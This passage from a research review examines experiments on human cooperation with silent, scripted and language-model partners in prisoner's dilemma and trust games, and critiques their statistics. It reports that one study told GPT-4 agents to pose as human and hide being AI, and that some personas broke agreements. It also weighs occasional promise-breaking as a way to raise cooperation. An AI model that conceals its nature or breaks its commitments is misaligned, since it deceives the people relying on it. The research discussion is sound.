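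It is unclear what this explanation predicts for a machine. A person who types "I'll cooperate" to a chatbot may dislike breaking their word, whoever is at the other end. But when Vanberg switched deciders to a new partner who had received a promise from someone else, 54% of them rolled, whether or not they had made a promise themselves. People seem to feel obliged to the particular person they made a promise to, and they may not feel obliged to a machine at all.

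In either case, the effect depends on the human making a promise. If only the AI promises to cooperate, the effect should be small, though the AI's message could still help the two players coordinate.

### Commitments and norms in groups

People in a group can also commit to cooperating with one another. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), in *Communication, Commitment, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, tested whether discussion works through such commitments or by making people care more about the group. If it makes people care more, discussion should help most when each contribution does the group a lot of good. If it works through commitments, its effect should not depend on how much good a contribution does. Anwar and Georgalos cite the experiment as evidence for the commitment explanation.

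But talk can work even when group members don't exchange promises. Koukoumelis and colleagues had groups of four play a public goods game for ten rounds. In some groups, one randomly chosen member could send the others a text message, but they could not reply. The experimenters screened the messages and allowed no threats or offers of side payments.

*Leading by words* reports that, without messages, average contributions fell from 57% of the available money in the first round to 19% in the last. With a single message before the first round, contributions started at 90% and were still at 83% in the ninth. A message also raised contributions when groups played only once, so players were not just building a reputation to exploit later.

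One explanation is that messages bring to mind a social norm, a shared rule about how people should behave in the situation. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, argues that norms explain the effect of talk in one-shot dilemmas better than group identity does. Norms could also explain why free-form messages work better than announced numbers, since a number shows others what the sender intends but not why they should contribute.

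Experimenters can observe contributions and messages but not norms, so the message in Koukoumelis and colleagues' experiment may only have told conditional cooperators what to expect from each other. A better test would vary whether the message appeals to fairness while keeping the proposed contribution the same.

If people follow the norm once someone has reminded them of it, a one-way reminder from an AI should work about as well as one from a person. This is most likely in a group with other human members, who benefit when a person contributes. When the only partner is a machine, people may decide that the norm does not apply.

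### Feeling part of a group

Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes (1988) tested whether discussion works by making people feel part of a group. They divided participants at random into two subgroups and let some of them discuss the dilemma within their subgroup. They also varied whether contributions went to the participant's own subgroup or to the other one. Discussion raised contributions substantially only when the money went to the participant's own subgroup. If discussion had made people more generous in general, it would have raised contributions in both cases.

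*Social Identity and Cooperation in the Commons* (1994) describes how a shared identity could increase cooperation by leading people to see other group members' interests as similar to their own and to take those members' well-being into account.

But promises could also explain the result, because participants had made promises only to members of their own subgroup. In a second experiment by the same researchers, promises were associated with more cooperation only in groups where everyone had promised. The classic experiments with irrelevant talk are also evidence against the group identity explanation, though the results from talk about farming in Namibia suggest that group identity may still have a smaller effect.

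If talk works mainly through group identity, friendly conversation should raise cooperation less with an AI than with a person, and the effect should be larger when people believe the AI is human than when they know it is an AI. Anwar and Georgalos cite Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), who found that a response that makes people feel heard has less effect once they know it came from an AI.

### What to look for in experiments with AI

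Several of these explanations can be true at once. *The path to cooperative action during group social dilemmas* (Pavitt, 2018) describes talk as interacting with group identity, norms of reciprocity and equity, and trust. In a single conversation, players can learn what to expect, make promises and grow closer, so an overall rise in cooperation with an AI would not show which of these was responsible. The table lists what each explanation predicts if it is the main reason talk works, and which changes to an experiment should then matter.

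| Main reason talk works | One-shot game with an AI | Repeated game with an AI | What should change the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Little or no effect, unless people dislike exploiting an AI | About the same effect as between people, if the AI's messages are credible | Whether the AI keeps its word, and how likely people think it is to cooperate before any talk |
| Guilt | Much smaller effect than between people | Much smaller effect than between people | Whether a person receives the AI's winnings |
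| Dislike of breaking one's word | Similar effect to that between people, if they feel bound by a promise to a machine | Same as in a one-shot game | Whether the human makes a promise |
| Norms | Similar effect to that between people, if they think the norm covers machines | Same as in a one-shot game | Whether the message appeals to a norm, and whether other people benefit |
| Group identity | Smaller effect than between people | Smaller effect than between people | Whether people know that the partner is an AI, and whether they see it as part of their group |

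## Experiments with machine partners that are silent or speak from a script

Before language models, the machine partners in these experiments were either silent or picked their messages from a list. People usually cooperate less with silent machines than with other people, although the gap depends on the game and the country. Scripted messages raised cooperation with machines in several later experiments. But in the best known of these, participants did not know they were playing with a machine, so it is weak evidence that communication can overcome a bias against machines.

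### People expect machines to cooperate and exploit them anyway

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish, or because they expect it to cooperate and are happy to take advantage. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested these two explanations experimentally in *Algorithm exploitation*. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and had each play one game once, with either an anonymous person or an AI. Participants knew which kind of partner they had, could not communicate with it, and reported what they expected it to do. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role, so the experimenters could truthfully describe it as similar to people.

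There were four games, with each point worth two US cents:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were T = 100, R = 70, P = 30 and S = 0.
- In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could then give both players 70, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.
- Chicken was like the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual defection was the worst outcome for both players. They got 0 each, while a lone cooperator got 20.
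- In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation paid 100 each, and a player who defected got 50 whatever the partner did.

| | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust game, first player** | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| **Trust game, second player** | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
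| **Chicken** | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| **Stag hunt** | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a person. But they cooperated clearly less with the AI in the prisoner's dilemma, in Chicken, and as second players in the trust game, where a player who expects cooperation earns more by defecting. They treated AI and human partners about the same in the stag hunt and as first players in the trust game, where a player who expects cooperation earns most by cooperating too.

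The stag hunt results also make it unlikely that people mainly wanted to beat the machine. Defecting on a cooperative AI would have put a player 50 points ahead of it, but earned the player 50 points less than cooperating. People were not significantly more likely to defect on an AI than on a person.

The evidence that people cooperate less with an AI is much stronger for the trust game than for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Second players in the trust game were 41 percentage points less likely to cooperate with an AI than with a human, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The gaps in the other two games were 13 points each, and Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only lower cooperation with the AI. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.055 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.051 for Chicken, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

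In another game, the AI could take a risk that benefited the participant but could not earn the AI extra points. The participant could then share the proceeds equally or keep everything. When a person had taken the risk, 43% of participants shared, compared with 22% when an AI had taken it. Those who kept everything reported feeling less guilty if their partner was an AI.

These results suggest that reassurance has a limited effect on cooperation in a one-shot game. The second player in a trust game already knows that the AI has cooperated, so a promise from the AI would add no useful information. To raise cooperation in that position, a message would have to make people more reluctant to exploit the AI, for example by reminding them of a norm or getting them to make a promise themselves.

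### Does it matter who gets the machine's winnings?

People may feel less guilty about exploiting a machine because it has no use for money. Karpus and colleagues therefore repeated the trust game and Chicken with new participants, and told half of them that the AI was earning money for the institution it represented. People still exploited the AI in the trust game. In Chicken they cooperated more than before, but the researchers attribute this partly to greater caution and willingness to cooperate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

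People may care more about an individual beneficiary than about an institution, which is more abstract. *Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines* reports an online experiment with 1,198 participants that compared ways of paying out a machine's earnings. People showed much stronger social preferences, meaning concern for the partner's payoff as well as their own, when they knew that a person would receive the machine's money than when they knew that nobody would. When the experimenters did not say where the money went, people showed little concern for the machine and tended to form beliefs about the money that suited their own interests. A company might therefore increase cooperation with its AI agent by explaining whom the agent is acting for.

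But people may still cooperate less with a machine than with a person, even when the machine plays on someone's behalf. In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), participants in a laboratory experiment played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. They cooperated less with an artificial agent playing on behalf of a person than with other people, and they were more likely to defect on the agent while expecting it to cooperate. This is compatible with the payoff experiment, because people can care more about a machine when it earns money for someone and still care less about it than about a human player.

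However, Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no difference between partners in their one-shot games. Anwar and Georgalos describe the opposite pattern in earlier research, with the machine penalty clearest in one-shot games without communication. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, including the setting and who benefits from the machine's earnings, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

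In a related case, a person hands a decision over to a chatbot. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes research led by Fabian Dvorak at the University of Konstanz on algorithms that make choices affecting other people's earnings. According to the headline, trust suffered when people knew an AI was involved. Because the other player is still a person, the damage can't come only from indifference to a machine that has no use for money.

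### The United States and Japan

Most experiments of this kind have used participants in Western countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 participants in Japan with the Americans who had played the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma in the 2021 study. The researchers translated the original instructions and kept the same payoffs in points.

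| Cooperation rate | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust game, second player** | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The data do not justify the paper's claim that the exploitation of machines is absent in Japan. The researchers combined second players in the trust game with those who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In this group, 69% of Japanese participants cooperated with a person and 61% with an AI. The 8-point gap was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that they had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

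There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. In the trust game, the odds that American second players cooperated with an AI were 0.17 times the odds that they cooperated with a person, compared with 0.65 times for Japanese second players, a statistically significant difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference was in the same direction but was not significant.

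Participants in Japan also reported more guilt about exploiting a cooperative AI than those in the United States, averaging 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5. The Japanese reported about as much guilt for exploiting an AI as for exploiting a person.

This fits the idea that guilt restrains people from exploiting a partner, but the researchers asked about guilt only after the game, and they caution that the link is a correlation. They also warn against attributing the whole difference between the two countries to culture, since the countries differ in many other ways. The Japanese participants played between June and August 2021, so neither group had used the chatbots that are now part of everyday life. The machine penalty may have changed in both countries since then.

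### What disclosure costs in a long game

In a one-shot game, people can't learn from experience that a machine is a good partner. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether people learn this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without communication. They recruited 698 people to play at least 50 rounds with either another person or S++, an algorithm that adjusts its strategy during the game. They told about half the participants the truth about their partner, and told the rest that their human partner was a machine or that their machine partner was human.

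This design separates the effect of the partner's behavior from the effect of the label. Participants cooperated slightly more with the algorithm (46%) than with people (41%), mainly because cooperation between people declined over the 50 rounds and cooperation with the algorithm did not. But they cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a machine. When they knew the algorithm was a machine, they no longer cooperated more with it than with people. The researchers estimated that disclosure reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points.

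That loss is substantial but smaller than some later accounts suggest. Karpus and colleagues wrote in 2021 that cooperation "collapses" once people know they are playing with a machine.

The label made no significant difference in the first round. In the second and third, participants cooperated significantly less with a supposed machine, even when their partners had made the same choices up to then. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues later found a similar gap in repeated games but not in one-shot games.

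The algorithm may have caused some of the later gap. S++ has an aspiration level, the payoff per round that it treats as achievable, and it pursues mutual cooperation less as this level falls. The level fell further when participants knew they were playing with a machine, because they defected more. People's bias could therefore have made the algorithm less cooperative, which would have given them another reason to defect.

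To try to remove the bias, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. These participants behaved much like those who knew they were playing with a bot but had not received the advice. Neither the advice nor 50 rounds of experience was enough to remove the bias. Talking with the partner might still help, because a conversation is quite different from one sentence from an experimenter.

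### Promises to a computer

Psychologists were studying promises to computers by 1996, when Kiesler, Sproull and Waters published an experiment that compared how people play with human and computer partners. According to Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, earlier research shows that people break promises to a computer more easily than promises to a person.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that people dislike breaking their word, in which it doesn't matter who received the promise. If that version were right, people would keep promises to computers as often as promises to other people. Vanberg's experiment with switched partners also suggested that people feel bound mainly to the particular person they promised.

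But people who make promises to a computer may still cooperate with it more than they would have without promising, even if they break those promises more often than promises to a person.

### How S# chooses its moves and its messages

The best-known experiment with scripted talk used S# (pronounced "S sharp"), a version of the S++ algorithm that can send and respond to messages. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) first compared 25 algorithms in a wide range of two-player games. S++ did best overall when the algorithms played each other, but when it played with people, they reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. People also often failed to cooperate with each other in these games. The researchers suspected that S++ was missing cheap talk, which people use to coordinate.

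S++ starts by computing a set of strategies, which the researchers call experts, from the rules and payoffs of the game. The version that played with people had 13. Five were trigger strategies, which propose a way of sharing the gains and punish a partner who departs from it. Another five propose a way of sharing the gains but don't punish. The remaining three included one that maximizes its worst-case payoff and one that learns how the partner behaves and adapts to that behavior.

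The algorithm then repeats these steps throughout the game:

1. It estimates the potential of each expert, which is the highest average payoff that the expert could achieve.
2. It sets aside every expert whose potential is below the current aspiration level, α.
3. It picks one of the remaining experts and follows it for m rounds. It tends to stay with an expert that meets the aspiration level and to try others when payoffs fall short.
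4. It updates the aspiration level to λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R, where R is its average payoff over those m rounds and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly the level changes.

For example, suppose that a prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the aspiration level is 3, the players defect on each other for m rounds, and λᵐ is 0.8. The aspiration level then falls to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. An expert with a potential of 2.7, which S++ had previously excluded, is now a candidate. The algorithm therefore starts with a high target and gradually lowers it if its partner won't agree to a good deal.

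S# adds the ability to respond to its partner's proposals and to send messages. When the partner proposes a plan, S# considers only the experts compatible with it, as long as at least one of them also meets the aspiration level. Otherwise, S# ignores the proposal. The messages S# sends depend on the expert it is following. Each expert has a set of states, such as proposing a plan or punishing a defection, and events in the game move it from one state to another. Each change of state triggers messages from a fixed list that includes proposals, threats, praise and explanations.

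S# can do this without understanding language. Its messages describe what the current expert will do, so it usually carries out the plans it proposes. A person can learn within a few rounds that its messages are reliable, as the coordination explanation of talk requires.

### Cooperation with and without messages

In the final experiment by Crandall and colleagues, 66 volunteers played three repeated games with each other and with S#. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and one in which players do best by taking turns getting the higher payoff. In some conditions, both players could send messages from the same fixed list before each round. The table shows how often each pairing reached mutual cooperation.

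| Pairing | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | Infrequently | About twice as often |
| **A person and S#** | Infrequently | About twice as often, at a level similar to two people |
| **Two copies of S#** | About as often as two people with messages | More often than any other pairing |

The interface hid the partner's identity, and many participants could not tell S# from a person. The experiment therefore shows that scripted talk can increase cooperation when people don't know that their partner is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues later found that people cooperated less with S++ when told it was a machine, but S++ was silent in their experiment. Neither study tested how people treat S# when they know it is a machine.

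The sample was also small, and only one of the three games was a prisoner's dilemma. In the other two, mutual cooperation meant the outcome that best balanced the two players' gains. The doubling is therefore an average over games in which talk may help for different reasons.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the strategy. Without messages, S# is identical to S++, so both conditions start with the same experts and the same way of choosing between them. But when messages are allowed, the person receives messages from S#, and S# also takes account of the person's proposals when choosing its next move.

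An earlier version of S# could send messages but not respond to them. In a game where players took turns choosing from a shared set of blocks, it earned much more when playing with people if it could send messages. Sending messages was therefore useful even though the algorithm could not respond to replies, but the researchers say this inability limited it.

Friendliness does not seem to explain this, since S# sent less praise and significantly more threats and hostile messages than people did. Participants still rated S# and human partners similarly on intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of communication. A machine's messages may not need to be pleasant as long as they make its intentions clear.

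S#'s actions after its messages also mattered. Once both players were cooperating, S# rarely stopped, whereas many people did, and they almost always earned less as a result. A sizeable share of participants also broke agreements they had made. Crandall and colleagues estimated that human pairs would have done nearly as well as two copies of S# if every person had kept their word and continued cooperating once mutual cooperation began. This estimate assumes that nothing else in the players' behavior would have changed, but it suggests that much of the advantage of two talking machines came from reliability rather than eloquence.

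### Talking machines that people know are machines

Whether talk overcomes the machine penalty is tested more fairly when people know their partner is a machine. Whiting and colleagues used an undisguised talking robot in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2021). Their game had a safe solution, in which the players mostly kept to themselves, and a riskier one that was fair and paid both players more. According to a summary by Karpus and colleagues, human-robot pairs cooperated more efficiently than human pairs, but people still cooperated less with the robot than with other people. Both can be true because a robot that reliably aims for the higher-paying solution can make the pair more successful without removing people's bias against it.

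How a partner has behaved may matter more to people than whether it is an AI or a human. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), participants played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative or uncooperative partner, which was either an AI or a human. When the partner proposed cooperation in the first round, 80% to 90% of participants agreed, and more than 75% kept their promise. Over all the rounds, about 60% to 80% proposed cooperation, committed to it and then cooperated if their partner had done the same. This was true with both AI and human partners.

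People therefore responded strongly to whether the partner kept its commitments. But the experiment had no silent partners, so it can't show how much the proposals added to cooperation. A cooperative machine that never communicated might also have led people to cooperate within six rounds.

Maggioni and Rossignoli (2021), in *If it Looks like a Human and Speaks like a Human*, included a comparison without talk. They matched about 500 Italian university students with either a person or a humanoid robot and, for both kinds of partner, varied whether the partner spoke after the first round.

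In each round, each player had 3 euros to keep or give to the partner, who would receive double. The payoffs were therefore T = 9, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 0. Students played the first round online without knowing what kind of partner they had. They then came to a laboratory, met the partner and learned the result. If either player had kept the money, half of the partners responded aloud with an apology, a reprimand or an expression of disappointment before the next round.

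Maggioni and Rossignoli found that students cooperated more with people than with a robot, and more after a partner had spoken. The effect of speaking did not depend on whether the partner was a person or a robot. The words themselves probably caused the increase, because the experimenters fixed the partners' cooperation rate in the first round at 50% and chose at random which partners would speak. The partners made no promises about the next round, so the result fits the idea that a reminder of a norm can increase cooperation even when it comes from a machine.

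But the study may have been too small to detect a moderate difference between the effect of talk with a robot and its effect with a person. If the 500 students had divided evenly among the four combinations and about half had cooperated, the 95% margin of error for that difference would be about 18 percentage points. The real margin is probably wider, because partners spoke only when the first round had not ended in mutual cooperation.

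## One-shot games with language models that can talk

Two research teams let people talk freely with a language model before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which is a harder test for talk than a repeated game. In one experiment, talk raised cooperation about as much with a language model as with people. In the other, everyone could talk, and participants cooperated about as often with one version of GPT-4 as with each other, but they frequently exploited another version that always kept its promises.

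### Talk with a person and with a language model

In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models* (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, 2025), 192 participants played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a person or a language model, and half of them could communicate with their opponent. The study included all four combinations, so it could measure the effect of communication with each kind of opponent. Cooperation was roughly 10 to 15 percentage points lower with the language model than with people. Communication raised the likelihood of cooperation "by 88%" with both, but participants still cooperated less with the language model.

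An 88% increase could refer to the cooperation rate or to the odds of cooperating, which are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting. The table applies both readings to the same hypothetical cooperation rates for games without communication.

| Partner | Without talk | With talk, if the odds rise by 88% | With talk, if the rate rises by 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 50% | 65% | 94% |
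| **Language model** | 38% | 54% | 71% |

"Likelihood" could refer to the odds or the rate of cooperation, but it probably refers to the odds, because researchers usually analyse yes-or-no choices with logistic regression, which produces odds ratios. An 88% rise in the rate would also be impossible if more than 53% of people cooperated without talk. In this example, it would nearly double the gap between the two partners, from 12 points to 23.

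If the 88% refers to odds, talk raised cooperation by at most about 16 percentage points with either partner. That is less than the 22 points implied by Balliet's average for written messages between people, but well within the range found in studies of people.

Some participants could communicate and others could not, but each may have played both a human and a language model. Niszczota and colleagues found that people cooperated more with a language model if they had already played with humans, which can only be observed when the same people play both. However, this finding may come from the paper's other experiment, in which 100 people played thirty-round games against a human, a simple bot and a language model. If it also holds in one-shot games, the gap between cooperation with humans and with language models depends partly on which partner people meet first.

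### How large a difference the experiment could miss

Niszczota and colleagues report that communication worked equally well with both partners. The strength of this evidence depends on how small a difference between the two communication effects a sample of 192 could detect.

Suppose first that each participant met only one kind of partner, which leaves 48 people in each of the four cells. If about half of them cooperate, the variance of a single choice is 0.25. The difference between the two communication effects combines four averages, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.25/48), or 14.4 percentage points. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level only if the true difference were at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 40 percentage points.

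If each participant met both partners, each cell has 96 people, and comparing each person's two choices removes some of the noise. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between those choices, the standard error falls to 7.2 points.

| | 95% margin of error | Difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| **Each participant met one kind of partner** | 28 points | 40 points |
| **Each participant met both kinds** | 14 points | 20 points |

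If talk raised cooperation by 15 points with people but had no effect with a language model, the experiment would have only an 18% chance of detecting that difference when each participant met one kind of partner, and a 55% chance when each met both. So "equally" means that the researchers did not find a difference, and a substantial one could still exist.

Talk had a similar effect with both partners, which favours norms or promises over guilt as the reason it works, but the sample is too small to rule out guilt.

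### One model with three personas

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment that varied the character of the machine. The researchers recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. They told half of them whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", while the other half knew only that their partners could be either. Each student played ten rounds, with a new partner in each, so every round was a one-shot game. Before each choice, both players wrote two short messages in their own words.

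The payoffs were T = 80, R = 70, P = 40 and S = 10, and each point was worth 0.06 yuan. A player who defects gains 10 points if the partner cooperates and 30 if the partner defects. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating costs the player an average of 30 − 20p points. A believable promise from the partner can reduce that cost from 30 points to 10 but can't remove it.

All the machine partners ran on GPT-4 with the same instructions, apart from a few sentences describing a persona:

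- The cooperative agent was to care about its partner's payoff and feelings, and to help the partner as well as itself.
- The selfish agent was to maximize its own payoff and ignore its partner's payoff and feelings.
- The fair agent was to maximize its own payoff but also value fairness and its partner's interests, while giving its own interests more weight.

To write its first message, the agent had to work through the payoffs, choose the pair of moves it considered ideal and try to persuade its partner to go along. To make its decision, it had to review the earlier rounds, consider whether to trust its current partner and choose in line with its persona. The researchers told it to act as a human and not to reveal that it was an AI, even when the students already knew. They did not instruct it to propose cooperation or to keep or break promises.

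The students who knew what they were playing with cooperated 3.8 percentage points less with fair agents than with people (d = −0.11), a difference that was not statistically significant. They cooperated 16.9 points less with cooperative agents (d = −0.52) and 26.5 points less with selfish ones (d = −0.97).

Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents overcome the machine penalty. But they did not specify in advance how small a difference would count as equal cooperation, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.4 points more cooperation with fair agents than with humans to 13.1 points less. The data are therefore compatible with no penalty and with one as large as the gap Niszczota and colleagues found.

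### Agreements made and broken

Ten annotators with research experience in game theory read the messages and recorded whether each pair had agreed to cooperate. The table shows how often pairs agreed, and how often each side then defected, in the half of the experiment where students knew what their partners were.

| Partner | Pairs that agreed to cooperate | Students who broke the agreement | Partners who broke the agreement |
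|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| **Fair agent** | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% |
| **Cooperative agent** | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| **Selfish agent** | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

The agreement rate for human pairs is uncertain, because the paper's significance tests imply a figure of about 80%. With either figure, GPT-4 was at least as good as people at getting partners to agree. *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), the first version of the paper, reports that humans declared an intention to cooperate 83.3% of the time, compared with more than 99% for all three kinds of agent. A promise from an agent therefore gave the student almost no information about the agent's persona.

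The table also complicates the claim that fair agents overcame the machine penalty. Students broke 57% of their agreements with fair agents, compared with 45% of those with people. Multiplying the share of pairs that agreed by the share of students who kept their word shows that students kept an agreement in 38% of all choices with fair agents and in 41% to 44% of those with people. This gap is about as small as the gap in overall cooperation, but only because fair agents reached more agreements.

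Perhaps the fair agents persuaded reluctant students to agree, and those students were the most likely to defect. This could explain part of the difference in broken agreements, but probably not all of it. If 80% of human pairs agreed, fair agents obtained 7.5 more agreements per 100 pairs. Even if students broke all of these, they would still have broken 53% of their other agreements with fair agents.

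The result also depends on whose cooperation we count. If each player's choice after an agreement is independent of the other's, both players would have kept an agreement in about 34% of rounds with fair agents, 26% with cooperative agents and 23% to 24% between people. By this estimate, joint cooperation was higher with both kinds of agent than between people, because the agents kept their promises much more often, even though students treated them worse.

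### Why people exploited agents that always kept their word

Cooperative agents kept every agreement, but students broke more than two-thirds of theirs. Distrust does not explain this, since students rated the trustworthiness of cooperative agents at 2.4 on average on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for fair agents and −0.6 for other people.

Financial incentives also don't explain why students kept their word more often with people than with cooperative agents. Cooperative agents always cooperated, so a student gave up only 10 points by keeping an agreement with one. Human partners kept their side 55% of the time, so keeping an agreement with a person meant giving up an average of 19 points.

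Karpus and colleagues had found the same pattern with machines that did not talk, which people expected to cooperate and exploited anyway. Conversation did not prevent this exploitation, even though students rated the cooperative agents' messages as clearer, more courteous and more complete than people's.

Guilt is one possible reason, because students rated all three kinds of agent lower than people on the capacity to feel. But guilt can't easily explain why students exploited the fair agents less than the cooperative ones, since they rated both lower than people.

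Wang and colleagues favour an explanation based on norms. After the games, students guessed how often other participants in their condition had cooperated, with a bonus for a correct answer. The guesses were highest among students who had played with fair agents. Among those who had played with cooperative agents, some expected others to reciprocate and some expected them to take advantage. These guesses predicted a student's own cooperation better than any other rating.

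This evidence is weaker than it appears because students guessed after playing, so their choices may have influenced their guesses, as in the studies of guilt and promises. Students who played with fair agents also expected much more cooperation from others than students who played with people did (d = 0.65), but they did not cooperate more.

The exploitation may occur only in one-shot games. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* used six-round games, in which the partner could respond to a defection, and found that participants were more likely to cooperate with a cooperative AI than with an uncooperative one.

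But many real encounters are closer to a one-shot game. Wang and colleagues give the example of human drivers, who are more likely to refuse the right of way to a self-driving car than to another human driver. The driver will probably never meet that car again and can be fairly sure it will brake.

### Would it help to break a promise now and then?

Wang and colleagues plotted each student's cooperation rate against how often the agents broke their promises. The fitted curve rises at first, then falls as broken promises become common. The researchers describe occasional breaches as part of "strong reciprocity", a willingness to cooperate combined with a readiness to stop when others don't. The curve alone doesn't show that programming an agent to break a few promises would make people more cooperative.

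The curve can't support that conclusion, because it combines the three personas. The cooperative agents never broke a promise, so they are all at zero. The fair agents are mostly at low rates and the selfish agents at high ones. Comparing agents that never broke promises with agents that occasionally did therefore largely means comparing cooperative agents with fair ones. Fair agents also reached more agreements, wrote different messages and seemed more intelligent to the students. Any of these differences could have raised cooperation.

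The increase is also modest. If the published coefficients are on the usual log-odds scale, the curve peaks when agents break about 18% of their promises. Cooperation there is about 6 percentage points higher than when agents break none, assuming about half of people cooperate.

The researchers also did not control when an agent broke its word. The fair agents chose after reading the student's messages and reviewing earlier rounds. Annotators who read the agents' reasoning judged that the fair agents usually broke their word to avoid risk or unequal payoffs. An agent may therefore have defected because a student's messages sounded unreliable, which would mean that the student and the agent influenced each other's behavior.

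An agent that sometimes breaks promises gives people less financial reason to cooperate. Students gave up about 12 points by cooperating with a fair agent that kept 90% of its agreements, compared with 10 points with a cooperative agent. If broken promises did increase cooperation, they must have changed how students saw the agent or what they thought it deserved. A proper test would give all agents the same persona and messages and randomly vary only how often they broke their promises.

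### Different cities, different partners

Another weakness of the comparison between personas is that Wang and colleagues randomly assigned students to different orders of play, but not to different kinds of partner from a single pool. Among students who knew what they were playing with, those paired with fair agents took part in Xi'an in March 2024, while those paired with humans or with cooperative or selfish agents took part in Kunming in April and May. In one of the two sessions with fair agents, 78% of the students were women and the average age was 25, compared with about 48% women and an average age of 21 or 22 in the sessions with human partners.

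The main comparison between fair agents and people therefore also compares students in two cities. If students in Xi'an were generally more cooperative, the fair agents would have looked better than they were. The finding about cooperative agents is more reliable because the students who played with them and those who played with people were all in Kunming and played three weeks apart.

Among students who did not know what their partners were, cooperation was 2.2 points lower with fair agents than with people (95% confidence interval from 7.5 points higher to 11.9 points lower). The sessions with fair agents and with people both took place in Xi'an, on consecutive days. This result supports the claim that people cooperate with fair agents about as much as with each other. It is only a partial check, because these students could generally tell afterwards whether they had played with people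 or machines but did not know from the start.

The same check weakens the claim that fair agents do better than cooperative ones. Students who did not know what their partners were cooperated only 4.1 points more with fair agents than with cooperative agents, and the difference was not significant. Among students who knew, the difference was 13.1 points. In both comparisons, the students paired with fair agents came from a different city than those paired with cooperative agents.

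Wang and colleagues also ran simulations in which agents played each other, using GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All the models followed their personas, but with the same fair persona, GPT-4 broke the fewest promises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the most, so prompting a model to be fair does not guarantee a particular level of reliability. No people took part in the simulations, so we don't know how people would respond to the models other than GPT-4.

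### Two gaps, but only one measure of what talk adds

The results of the two experiments may be compatible. Niszczota and colleagues found a gap of 10 to 15 points between people and a language model. Wang and colleagues found almost none with fair agents, but the uncertainty around that result includes gaps of up to 13 points. In their data, the gap also ranged from about 4 points to 27, depending on the persona, so the two experiments could differ because their language models behaved differently. In a repeated game, Anwar and Georgalos found no shortfall in cooperation with an AI once players could talk.

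In a large online experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), trust, fairness, trustworthiness, cooperation and coordination all fell when ChatGPT took over a human partner's decisions. A willingness to exploit machines is unlikely to fully explain these results, because players can lose by failing to coordinate. People may also be less sure what a language model will do, and talking with it could reduce that uncertainty.

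Of the two experiments with conversation, only the one by Niszczota and colleagues measures the communication effect. Wang and colleagues report results only for games with talk, so their comparison shows the partner effect but not whether students would have cooperated just as much with a silent fair agent.

They did collect the data needed to find out. Every student also played ten rounds without talk, half of them before the rounds with talk and half afterwards. With 144 students for each kind of partner, a standard deviation of about 30 points and a correlation of 0.5 between a student's two cooperation rates, the margin of error for comparing the communication effects of fair agents and people would be about 7 points, half the margin in the more favorable version of Niszczota and colleagues' design. Comparing each student's cooperation with and without talk would also remove any fixed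 difference in cooperation between students in the two cities, but not a difference in how strongly they respond to talk.

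## Repeated games with a language model that can talk

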